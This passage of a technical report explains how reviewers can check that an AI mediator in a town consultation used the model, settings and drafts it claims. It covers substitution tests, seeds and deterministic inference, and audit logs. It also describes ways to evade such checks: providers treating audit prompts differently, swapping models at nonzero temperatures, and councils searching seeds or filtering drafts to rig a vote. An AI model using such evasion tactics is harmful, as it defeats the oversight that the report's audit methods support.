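| Asking the model what it is | The model's description of itself | Usually the right family and developer, but rarely the right size or precision |
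| Benchmark | Scores on standard questions | 78.2% for Llama 3 70B and 77.8% for its compressed version on one test |
| Model equality test | Two large samples of text | No better than chance when the compressed version wrote 20% of the sample |
| Exact match | Texts generated without random sampling | No exact matches between commercial services and a local copy over 100 prompts |
| Log-probabilities | The probabilities that the service reports for its tokens | The strongest signal, but many services report few or none |

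Text classifiers are much better at telling models apart when the models are less alike. Earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite reached about 98% accuracy between unrelated models and about 80% between larger and smaller models in the same series. A reviewer of the town's consultation could therefore expect to detect a completely different model more easily than a compressed version of the named one.

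The exact-match result shows why legitimate variation in output makes it hard to verify which model was used. Even when a provider runs the named model without random sampling, differences in hardware and software can change the text. Providers also choose their own sampling settings and may add a default system prompt. A useful test has to allow for this variation and still detect a different model.

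### API-TAIL, step by step

Mei and colleagues designed API-TAIL, published in October 2026, to check whether the named model produced the text, using only the returned text and a downloadable copy of the claimed model. It looks for individual responses that stand out, which a substitute model produces when it handles some of the requests. An honest provider's settings tend instead to make all responses a little more or less probable under the claimed model.

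The procedure is as follows:

1. The reviewer sends the service a set of ordinary prompts, typically 200, and keeps one response to each.
2. The reviewer feeds each response through a local copy of the claimed model, which gives a probability for every possible next token at every position. The surprisal of the token that actually appears is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal.
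3. The reviewer compares this with the surprisal that the claimed model's own choices would have on average. At position t and temperature T, let s_t(T) be the actual surprisal, H_t(T) the expected surprisal and σ_t²(T) its variance. Temperature is the setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Adding up over the whole response gives S(T) = Σ(s_t(T) − H_t(T)) and V(T) = Σσ_t²(T). The standardised score is z(T) = S(T)/√V(T).
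4. The reviewer does not know the provider's temperature, so the software tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01. It keeps the one that brings the sum of all the z scores closest to zero. This is temperature alignment, and it removes most of the shift that the responses have in common.
5. The reviewer counts the responses whose z is still above 3.
6. If the count exceeds a threshold, the service fails the audit.

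For example, if a response has a total surprisal of 140, an expected total of 100 and a variance of 100, then z = (140 − 100)/√100 = 4, which is above 3, so the response counts as atypical. If z followed a normal distribution exactly, only about one honest response in 740 would exceed 3. Real services don't fit that distribution exactly, so the researchers ran experiments to set a threshold for the number of atypical responses. They ran the claimed model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, cutoffs, repetition penalties, precisions and system prompts. For each configuration, they found the count that honest audits exceeded at most 5% of the time, and they used the largest of these counts as the threshold. It was between five and eight atypical responses out of 200.

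The test needs temperature alignment. When the researchers fixed the temperature at 1, a single threshold had to allow for every legitimate temperature, and the test's power fell to zero in three of their four experimental settings.

### What API-TAIL detects and misses

The four settings paired each of two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, with response limits of 30 and 400 tokens. On 26 honest services whose exact settings the researchers did not know, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 0.069. To measure power, they mixed real outputs from other models into text from the claimed model. With 200 requests and 10% of the responses replaced, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and setting. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes of computing on one GPU.

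All three exceptions involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed Qwen model. In two of them, with short responses, the power was 0.33 and 0.42, and it rose to 0.62 and 0.71 with 400 requests. In the third, the older release ran on its developer's own platform and wrote longer responses. There the test had no power against 10% substitution and reached only 0.07 when a quarter of the responses came from the older model. Sending 400 requests made no difference. This is a problem for the town, because a contractor who used the wrong model by accident would probably use an adjacent release of the right one.

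A failed audit does not prove that a service substituted another model. One service that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones. Passing an audit does not establish the model's numerical precision either, since services running heavily compressed 4-bit versions passed nearly every audit with short responses. A reviewer should treat a failure as a reason to ask the contractor for an explanation.

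In principle, a reviewer could score the drafts in a published log the same way, if the log contained each draft's complete input and its text before any human edits. A single batch of 16 drafts would be far too small, so the reviewer would need drafts from many groups or questions. The reviewer would also need to recalculate the thresholds, because Mei and colleagues used chat conversations, code and mathematics, which are quite different from a mediator's long prompts full of residents' opinions. If the log also gives the random seed, the reviewer can use a tighter check of individual tokens, which Karvonen and colleagues developed.

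### What is left for closed models

Nobody outside the developer can run API-TAIL on a closed model, because the scores require the model's full probabilities at every position. Setting the threshold also requires generating thousands of honest responses from a known copy. A reviewer can instead compare the contractor's service with the developer's own.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test whether a service is running the model it names by using five simple prompts that ask for a choice from a fixed set, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models asked to choose at random tend to favour certain options, and these differ between models. The reviewer sends each prompt 50 times, uses a chi-squared test to compare the distribution of answers with 1,000 stored answers from the developer's service, and combines the five results into one p-value.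 The researchers tried 16 models, using each in turn as the claimed model and the other 15 as substitutes. The average evidence of a mismatch was clearly stronger for all 240 substitutions than for honest services. For the four models whose costs they analysed, an audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, similarly use requests for random numbers and strings, and also estimate what share of requests went to a different model. Lu and colleagues reduce false accusations by collecting reference answers in every permitted configuration. They tested their method on both closed and open models.

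These comparisons assume that the developer's own service is running the right model. A reviewer can use them to catch a dishonest reseller, but if the developer's servers have a fault like Anthropic's in 2025, the reference answers may reflect the same fault. The comparisons also test a service only on the day of the audit, so they give no direct evidence about drafts from the previous month. A provider that recognised an audit could treat its questions differently from ordinary requests.

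The council could partly deal with the timing problem by having someone independent of the contractor send the same probe questions at the start, middle and end of the consultation, and by publishing all the answers. A sudden change in the answers would show that the model or its settings had changed, even if nobody could tell which.

If the provider cooperates, an auditor can prepare for the check. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes training small additions to a model that make certain words more frequent in the summaries of its reasoning. An auditor with a secret key can then look for this pattern. But the pattern is in the summary, and the provider might generate the answer separately. The town would then have evidence about the reasoning trace, but not necessarily about the draft.

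### Evidence from the hardware

Hardware attestation can check which model was loaded without relying on the wording of its output. Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the machine and sign a measurement of the software loaded at launch. A reviewer checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, then compares the measurement with the one expected for the named model and its software. The reviewer has to trust the manufacturer instead of the provider's word.

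Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a throughput loss of about 1–3% on a well-configured system, although standard software could lose 30–40%. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports losses of 4–8% on Nvidia's older H100 chips.

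The main obstacle is that the provider has to cooperate. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, evaluated 50 defences for AI services and found that customers could not by themselves adopt any of the hardware or cryptographic protections against a provider. The town would have to make attestation a condition of the contract. Cai and colleagues add that reviewers need trustworthy fingerprints of the weights to compare with the measurement, as well as open-source software around the model. A closed developer could publish a fingerprint without releasing the weights, but outsiders would then know only that the same secret file was used each time.

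Attestation is also weaker against someone with physical access to the machine, as the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) discusses. This matters if the council runs the mediator on a server in its own building, because the organisation under review then controls the hardware. The measurement describes the software at launch, so the software would also have to sign each draft to link it to the attested model.

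A cryptographic proof of the whole computation would not rely on the chip, but it is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 126-word statement, the average length in the Habermas Machine trials, would take about five days.

### Retired models and the case for open weights

Companies withdraw old models. Both versions of GPT-3.5 in the 2023 drift study are now unavailable, and Michaelov and colleagues point out that nobody can replicate research on a closed model once it has been withdrawn. The model used in the town's consultation would eventually be withdrawn too. Residents could still read the log, compare the statement with their submissions and count how many drafts used the fairness framing. But if only one of 16 drafts used it, nobody could generate another 200 to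 check whether that rate was typical, or remove the list of themes from the prompt to see what changed.

According to Michaelov and colleagues, a closed provider could reduce this problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period and giving trustworthy assurances about both. They knew of no provider that did all this. A council that uses a closed model could ask the provider for access until the deadline for legal challenges has passed. It could also generate a few hundred extra drafts while the model is still available, with and without the more contentious instructions, and publish them with the log. Later reviewers would have some evidence, but only on the questions the council had thought to ask.

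With an open-weight model, a reviewer can run the same weights years later. Michaelov and colleagues recommend recording where and when the model was downloaded, keeping a copy if the licence allows, and reporting the hardware and software, which also affect the output. A reviewer with the weights can study the model without any instructions or filters a provider might add, which helps separate the model's contribution from that of the surrounding system. A correctly named model can still have values built in by its training, but reviewers could investigate those values for as long as somebody kept the file.

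A council that rules out closed products has to arrange hosting and may get a less capable mediator, since companies report very high performance for those products. The Habermas Machine's success against Gemini 1.5 Pro suggests that the loss in quality may be smaller for this task than for others, but a town does not have the ratings from hundreds of groups that DeepMind used for tuning.

Hosting costs depend heavily on model size. Mei and colleagues ran their scoring for models of 27 and 31 billion parameters on a single GPU, while Asad and Grunseid used eight GPUs for a model with 397 billion. The council would also need staff to maintain the system. Renting an open-weight model from a provider avoids most of this work, but reviewers again have to check what the provider is running.

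The price of generating text hardly matters at this scale. If 40 residents each wrote 200 words, sending all the submissions to a model 16 times would take roughly 170,000 tokens. At the September 2026 prices that Miao and colleagues list, the input would cost about 70 cents with Claude Opus 5.5 and half a cent with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The council should therefore compare the quality of the models' statements. It could give an open and a closed model the submissions from an earlier consultation and ask residents which statements they prefer, without telling them which model wrote which. If residents see little difference, the council can choose the open model, which reviewers can keep, with little loss of quality.

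## Sampling settings and seeds: whether a published draft can be generated again

A reviewer who has the town's complete prompt and the right model can run the request again, but will probably get a different draft. The difference usually doesn't mean the town did anything wrong, because the software normally uses some randomness when it picks each token from the model's probabilities. To repeat those picks, the reviewer needs the sampling settings and seed, which are easy to log, and the same conditions on the machine that ran the model, which are harder to reproduce.

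### How the software picks the next token

The model first gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, explain how the software turns these scores into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

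This formula is the softmax function. Suppose the town's mediator has written "Residents support the charge if it is", and only three words can follow:

| Next word | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| efficient | 2.0 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| fair | 1.0 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| temporary | 0.0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

A lower temperature makes the most likely word even more likely to be chosen. If a draft's framing depended on this one word choice, about four drafts out of 16 would focus on fairness at a temperature of 1, and about two at 0.5. The organisers' choice of temperature therefore affects how many fairness drafts reach the ranking.

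The software can also apply cutoffs. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose the contractor sets top-p to 0.85 and the software applies it after the temperature. At a temperature of 1, "fair" remains available because "efficient" accounts for only 66.5%. At 0.5, "efficient" exceeds 85% alone, so the software discards "fair", and no draft can use it at this point however many the mediator generates. Someone reading the two settings in a log would have little reason to suspect that "fair" had been ruled out.

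### What a seed fixes

A computer normally draws random numbers from an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so sampling with a known seed can be repeated as long as the model, input, settings and arithmetic are also the same.

According to Karvonen and colleagues, most modern software for running language models uses the Gumbel-max rule to pick tokens. This includes vLLM, a widely used open-source program. The software draws a noise value g_i for each token and picks the token with the highest value of

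z_i + T × g_i

Each noise value is −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. This rule picks each token with its softmax probability.

Suppose the town's seed gives noise values of 0.1 for "efficient", 1.5 for "fair" and −0.3 for "temporary". At a temperature of 1, the totals are 2.1, 2.5 and −0.3, so the software writes "fair". At 0.5, the totals are 2.05, 1.75 and −0.15, so it writes "efficient". A reviewer who has the seed but doesn't know the temperature may therefore not be able to generate the same draft.

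The reviewer also needs to know the sampling method. Some programs lay the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draw a single random number, and pick the token whose interval contains that number. Even with the same seed, this method would generally produce a different text from Gumbel-max.

Each draft also needs its own seed. If the contractor used one seed for all 16 drafts, a perfectly repeatable system would write the same draft 16 times.

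### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same text

The softmax formula divides by the temperature, so it is undefined at a temperature of zero. Software usually handles this setting by always taking the token with the highest logit. With no random draws, the text should be the same on every run, but it often differs.

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Calculating a logit involves a huge number of additions, so a different order can change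 its last digits.

The order of the additions changes with the number of requests the server is handling. To use a GPU efficiently, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the software may divide up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the order depends on which part of the chip finishes first, at least for ordinary text generation, because the same batch gives the same result each time. A word in the town's draft could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at the time, which a customer can't predict.

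These tiny differences affect the text when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and" something else. If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a change of 0.001 can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different word, and the rest of the text may diverge.

Rounding can also affect the output at temperatures above zero. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four models in batches of different sizes and measured how much the token probabilities changed. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. A known seed fixes the noise values but not the logits, so two runs with the same seed can still produce different text.

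Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 runs continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The most common of the 80 texts appeared only 78 times, so a reviewer who repeated one of these runs once on the same server would have had less than an 8% chance of getting the same text. A mediator's statement is much shorter, roughly 170 tokens in the Habermas Machine trials, so generating one involves fewer near-ties between candidate tokens.

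### Software that gives the same text every time

Thinking Machines Lab also replaced the GPU routines that add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. With the replacements, called batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 runs gave the same text, but generation was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42.

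Other developers soon built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (September 2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, another open-source program. The mode slows inference by about 34% on average. In one test of 50 trials, the ordinary mode produced 18 different texts from the same prompt, while the deterministic mode produced one. The deterministic mode also accepts a seed for each request and calculates the Gumbel noise from it, so a mediator can use a temperature above zero and still write repeatable drafts.

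A newer approach controls the shape of the batch without changing the GPU routines. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, November 2026) gives the protected request a row of fixed width in a batch with a fixed number of rows, and fills unused space with padding. The computer then always does the protected request's additions in the same order, even when the other requests change.

The researchers tested five models on three kinds of GPU. They ran each request ten times, batching it with different requests, and compared every pair of results. The texts matched in 52.59% of pairs with ordinary batching and in all pairs with BlockLock. The version of BlockLock that completes every request in the batch took 5–7% longer than ordinary vLLM, while vLLM's own batch-invariant mode took more than twice as long.

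BlockLock's guarantee applies to one fixed combination of hardware, software and batch size. A reviewer with a different type of GPU might get a different text even if the council did everything correctly. The tests used temperature zero, although Qi and colleagues expect the design to work with seeds. They covered only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large open-weight models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. The Qwen model in the Feynman test is a mixture of experts, so repeatable text is possible with this type of model. A council should still test its own model before promising repeatable text.

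Qi and colleagues describe two other systems from 2026. LLM-42 generates text the fast way, then checks it against the repeatable version and goes back if the two differ. CoRun processes each prompt separately, then generates the texts in a batch of constant size.

Running one request at a time on its own machine does not always let a council avoid the problem. On one type of GPU, Qi and colleagues got different texts from the same request even with nothing else in the batch. At step 280 a logit had changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which gave another token the highest score. The variation stopped when they switched off a default software component. Before the consultation opens, the council could run the same request 50 times and check that every result matches.

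Slower generation is a poor reason for a council to refuse to make its drafts repeatable. Even if each draft took twice as long, the delay would hardly matter in a consultation that needs 16 drafts at a time. It matters far more to a company that serves millions of requests, which may be why such companies have been reluctant to promise repeatable text.

### What hosted services offer

In 2023 OpenAI introduced a seed parameter and a "system fingerprint", which identifies the combination of model weights, infrastructure and settings used to produce a response. OpenAI promised only "mostly deterministic" results. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that responses can differ even if both the seed and the fingerprint match.

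OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed. In *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, users of OpenAI's developer forum reported that it works only through an interface called Chat Completions. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, users reported that it is now deprecated there, which normally means developers should stop relying on it.

Anthropic warns in its documentation that even at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic", as Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) report in *GYROval*, a study of cultural values in language models. They found in September 2026 that hosted services did not guarantee repeatable text.

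Some models no longer let customers choose the sampling settings. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists temperature, top-p and top-k as unsupported for Claude Opus 4.7 and says the model will ignore them. If the town's contractor used this service, its software could send a temperature of 0.2 and record 0.2 in the log, although the number had no effect on the drafts. *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a support thread for the coding tool Cursor, reports that sending a temperature to the same model on Amazon's Bedrock service caused an error. An error is more helpful to a reviewer, because the contractor has to notice it. The contractor should log which settings the service actually applied, or record that the provider chose them and did not disclose them.

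### Three standards for a match

A council that promises "reproducible" drafts could mean any of three things, and each requires different information in the log:

| Standard | What the reviewer checks | What the log needs | Can outsiders use it on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reproduction | The same request gives the same text, token for token | Complete input; model version and precision; temperature and cutoffs; sampling method; a seed for each draft; software version; GPU type; batch settings; the text before human edits | Not reliably |
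| Token-level verification | The model and seed would have picked the published tokens, allowing for rounding | The same, except for the batch settings | No, because they need the weights |
| Distributional check | Many new drafts have a similar spread to the published ones | Complete input; model version; temperature and cutoffs; every draft before human edits | Yes, while the provider still offers the model |

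Exact reproduction is the easiest result to explain to residents, since anyone can see that two texts are the same. A failure is much harder to interpret, because when two candidate words are almost equally likely, the choice between them can change all the text that follows. A draft that diverges at the tenth word might therefore come from a different model, or from the same model running on a busy server.

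For the distributional check, suppose that only one of the town's 16 published drafts uses the fairness framing. The reviewer generates 200 more drafts with the same input and settings, and 100 of them use that framing. If the mediator used it half the time, the chance of one or no fairness drafts in a batch of 16 would be 17/65,536, or about 1 in 3,900. The reviewer would have good reason to ask the council whether it left out other drafts that used the framing.

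The same check misses smaller discrepancies. If 50 of the 200 new drafts used the fairness framing, a batch of 16 would contain four on average, but about 6% of batches would contain one or none. The reviewer also has to decide what counts as a fairness draft, preferably before looking at the results.

Joshi and colleagues describe a looser standard, semantic stability, that lets the wording vary as long as the meaning or outcome stays the same. This standard would be risky for a mediator because an efficiency draft and a fairness draft both support the charge, and a reviewer who compared only their conclusions could count them as equivalent.

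### Token-DiFR, step by step

Token-level verification avoids the main weakness of exact reproduction, which is that one changed token can alter the rest of the text. Karvonen and colleagues call their method Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference". It works as follows:

1. The reviewer feeds the complete input and the published draft into a trusted copy of the model. The model processes the finished text in one pass, which is faster than writing it again, and gives logits for every position.
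2. At each position, the reviewer's software recreates the Gumbel noise from the logged seed, adds it to the logits and finds the token it would have picked. It always works from the published words before that position, so an earlier mismatch does not carry forward.
3. The software calculates a score. If t* is the published token and t̂ is the reviewer's, the score is δ = (z[t̂] + T × g[t̂]) − (z[t*] + T × g[t*]). It is zero when the tokens match, and grows as the published token falls further behind.
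4. If the cutoffs should have excluded the published token altogether, the score would be infinite, so the software caps it.
5. The reviewer averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold. The threshold comes from honest runs on acceptable hardware and software.

In the earlier example, at a temperature of 1, the totals were 2.1 for "efficient", 2.5 for "fair" and −0.3 for "temporary". The reviewer's software picks "fair". The score is 0 if the published draft also has "fair", 0.4 if it has "efficient" and 2.8 if it has "temporary". Rounding might explain an occasional score of 0.4, but a score of 2.8 is much harder to explain that way.

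When Karvonen and colleagues compared honest runs with their reference, over 98% of tokens typically matched. But 76–85% still matched when the provider had used the wrong seed, because many tokens in ordinary prose are so predictable that almost any noise leads to the same choice. So if the town's contractor reported an 80% match as a good result, it would be evidence that something was wrong. Scores from about 100 tokens were enough to separate runs with the wrong seed from honest ones almost perfectly.

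The method also detected models compressed to four bits per parameter. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, it reached an AUC of 0.9993 with 300 tokens. AUC here is the probability that a compressed run scores worse than an honest one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two statements of average length contain about 300 tokens, and a batch of 16 contains around 2,700, so unlike an audit without seeds, this check can work on the drafts from a single group.

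Smaller changes were harder to detect. When the honest runs of the same Qwen model came from several kinds of hardware, the standard score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens. A few thousand tokens were enough when the reviewer's hardware and software matched the provider's. This is a good reason to log the GPU type and software version, even though the method tolerates some differences.

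The seed also makes cheating harder. Without it, a reviewer might check only whether the published tokens have about the right average probability. Karvonen and colleagues passed such a test with a compressed model by adjusting its temperature until the average was right. Token-DiFR still detected the compression, because the provider also had to match specific tokens at specific positions.

At temperature zero, a reviewer can use the method without a seed. The researchers tried this on five companies serving the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B. Two had scores consistent with the precision they advertised, and three diverged more. Two of those three were using an older chat format with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference. A high score can therefore be a sign of hidden instructions as well as of a substituted or compressed model. But a provider could serve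 the advertised model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures, so this test provides little evidence about drafts written at a temperature of 0.7.

Some providers speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Karvonen and colleagues did not test Token-DiFR on it, and the version they outline for it would need a record of how the system arrived at each token. The town's contract could require the contractor either to switch speculative decoding off or to keep that record.

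### One text or the whole range

Joshi and colleagues argue against making deterministic text the main goal, because a language model assigns different probabilities to many possible texts and a single repeatable answer hides that range. In their experiments, deterministic runs underestimated how often models produced rare but dangerous outputs. They would rather keep the probabilities stable across runs than have every run produce the same words.

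This is a serious objection to running a mediator at temperature zero. In the example above, the model gives "fair" a 24.5% probability at temperature 1, but at zero the software would never choose it. Didenko and colleagues cite a similar result from a simple true/false test, in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 moved the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4 and tripled the variance of the estimate from 1/12 to 1/4. A council that published one temperature-zero statement and invited everyone to regenerate it could make residents think that their submissions led naturally to that statement.

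The objection is much weaker against a mediator that uses seeds. The council can generate 16 drafts at a temperature of 1, each with a different seed, and a reviewer can check each draft and see how they vary. The council can then publish a few hundred more, with seeds numbered from 1 upwards, and report how many used each framing. Joshi and colleagues themselves accept that identical outputs are extremely valuable for debugging and for some scientific audits.

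Residents will still mostly read the one statement the council gives them. A sentence beside it on how the trial drafts varied would be more useful to most people than a seed. It could report, for example, that 30 of 200 drafts made support conditional on a discount for low-income commuters.

### What a matching draft proves

If a reviewer regenerates the town's seventh draft token for token from the logged input, model, settings and seed, the council can't have rewritten a sentence in it afterwards or taken the text from another model. This is strong evidence that the organisers followed the procedure they recorded.

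A draft that can be generated again may still come from an unfair procedure. If the organisers prompted the model to begin with the benefits and treat objections as details, it will produce the same slanted draft every time. If they left out the submissions about early shifts, a rerun will also match, as long as the logged input leaves them out too. They might also have tried hundreds of seeds and published the 16 drafts they liked best.

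The settings can also be at fault. With a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.85, the mediator in the example could never write that residents support the charge if it is "fair". A reviewer who used the same settings would reproduce the council's 16 drafts exactly, and none would have the word in that sentence.

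## Logs of every draft: detecting selection, omission and later changes

A reviewer needs a record of every draft the mediator wrote, and of what happened to each one, to find out whether a council published only the drafts it liked. The reviewer can also use that record to recount the simulated vote and separate an official's edits from the model's text.

### What a complete log contains

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a dated, tamper-evident record that links technical facts, such as the model version, to decisions by named people. In the paper's example, a bank's chatbot has steered a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later the bank has to work out which model, prompt templates and settings were in use on the day of the conversation, and this information is typically scattered across configuration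 files and emails. A council facing a complaint about its congestion-charge statement would have the same problem.

For the town, a complete log would need these entries:

| Entry | What it records | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Question, prompt template, model version, settings, filters and voting rule, and who approved each | Compare what the council used with what it announced |
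| Request | Sequence number, time, complete input, seed | Repeat the request |
| Raw output | The full text, including refusals, errors and texts that broke off | Count the attempts as well as the successes |
| Filter decision | Draft number, the rule applied, time | Put discarded drafts back |
| Predicted ballots | Reward-model version, and a score for every resident and draft | Recount the simulated vote |
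| Residents' votes | Rankings as residents submitted them | Compare them with the predictions |
| Human edit | Text before and after, editor, time, reason | Separate the official's words from the model's |
| Decision | Approvals, exceptions and cancelled runs, with names and reasons | Find out who allowed a departure from the plan |

Records of failed requests matter as much as records of successful ones. If the contractor's software discards refusals and overlong texts, nobody can later tell whether a request was retried for a technical reason or because somebody disliked the draft.

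Edits need their own entries because Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator could revise the machine's drafts before sharing them. Suppose the town uses the mediator for ten groups of residents, and officials edit only the two statements that ask for a discount. Each edit might look harmless on its own, but the log would make the pattern obvious. Because the log contains everything residents wrote, the council may have to keep some of it private.

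### Recounting the vote

Suppose nine residents take part and the mediator writes three drafts. Draft A accepts the charge if low-income commuters get a discount. Draft B asks for earlier buses before the charge begins. Draft C supports the charge because it would cut traffic. The reward model predicts these rankings:

- four residents: A, then B, then C
- three residents: B, then C, then A
- two residents: C, then A, then B

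A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The majorities form a cycle, so the Schulze method compares chains of victories, each as strong as its weakest link:

| Comparison | Strongest chain from A | Strongest chain back to A |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A beats B: 6 | B beats C, C beats A: 5 |
| A and C | A beats B, B beats C: 6 | C beats A: 5 |

A has the stronger chain both times and wins. B comes second and C last.

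Now suppose an off-topic filter discards B because it is mostly about buses. C then beats A by 5 to 4. Removing the runner-up has made the last-placed draft the winner, so the council receives a statement about traffic instead of one about discounts.

If the published log starts after the filter, a reviewer will find two drafts and nine ballots, recount the ballots and confirm that C won. The reviewer could even regenerate both drafts from their seeds. The reviewer can find that A wins with B included only if the log contains B. The log must also include B's predicted rankings, unless the reviewer has access to the reward model to produce them.

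Many omissions don't affect which draft wins. Under the Schulze method, restoring a draft can change the winner only if that draft beats the winner head to head or through a chain of victories. B beats C easily, so removing B mattered. A reviewer with a hundred discarded drafts can restore them all, recount, and look for the ones that could have changed the result.

*Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections* (2024) gives an efficient method for stopping a particular candidate from winning a Schulze election by deleting other candidates. Using deletion to make a chosen candidate win is computationally hard in general, according to *Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting* (2012). That difficulty doesn't protect the town, because with 16 drafts there are only 2^15, or 32,768, ways to decide which of the other 15 to keep alongside the favored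 one, and an ordinary laptop can count the votes for all of them.

A simulated election is also easier to rig than a real one, because the organiser can see every ballot before finalising the list of candidates. The filter should therefore run before the reward model scores anything, and a reviewer can check that it did from the timestamps in the log.

C's win by 5 to 4 also depends on the predictions being right. If the reward model was wrong about one of the five residents it predicted would prefer C to A, A would have won even without B. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings during the deliberation so that they can correct mistakes. To do this, the software has to keep each person's ballot as well as the totals.

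Participants could also have a way to fill gaps in the list of drafts. In *Habermolt*, each person's AI representative can read all the opinions and add a candidate statement if it judges that an important position is missing. A resident's representative could write something close to draft B without knowing that B had existed. This would help only if the council's off-topic filter did not discard the new draft too.

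### Generating until the right draft appears

A council can also get the statement it wants by running the mediator repeatedly. Suppose it wants a statement that presents the charge as good for local shops, and the mediator uses this framing in 5% of drafts. If each run produces one draft, the chance that at least one of 50 runs uses the framing is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Even a framing that appears in 1% of drafts has about a 95% chance of appearing within 300 runs. The input for 50 runs, each using the same 40 residents' submissions, would cost a little over two dollars at the September 2026 price of Claude Opus 5.5.

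The council could then publish the draft with its true prompt, model version and seed, and a re-run might match it exactly.

Suppose the reviewer generates 200 more drafts and finds the shops framing in ten. A council that ran the mediator once had a 5% chance of getting that framing, while a council that ran it 50 times in search of it had a 92% chance. The published draft is therefore about 18 times more likely if the council was searching than if it ran the mediator once.

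This is a reason to ask questions, but far from proof. If the reviewer believed beforehand that one council in 50 would search in this way, seeing the draft raises the probability to only about 27%. Among 1,000 honest councils, about 50 would publish such a draft by luck. The reviewer can also go wrong by choosing what to test after reading the statement, since almost any statement is unusual in some respect. If the council's preferred framing is common, the published draft will not look unusual even if the council searched for it.

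A full log would show the reviewer all 50 requests and the 49 rejected drafts, and the council would have to explain why it kept the last one.

### Trying other prompts and models

Changing the seed is only one way to search. Scientists call the general problem p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Researchers have new opportunities for it when they use language models to label large numbers of texts and then run statistics on the labels, because a different prompt or model produces different labels.

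In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of model and prompt can change a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and several prompts, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Where human labels showed no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false one in 94.4% of cases. Where there was a real effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, at least one combination produced a false effect in 69.7% of cases.

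Even with the best models, honest researchers who picked a reasonable combination at random would reach an incorrect conclusion about 31% of the time. The risk was as low as 5% for detecting humour but above 65% for some models when identifying a text's ideology or frame. These error rates are a reason for caution if a reviewer plans to have a model count the fairness drafts. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone protected better against false positives than 100,000 labels from a model. Two people could read all two hundred short drafts instead.

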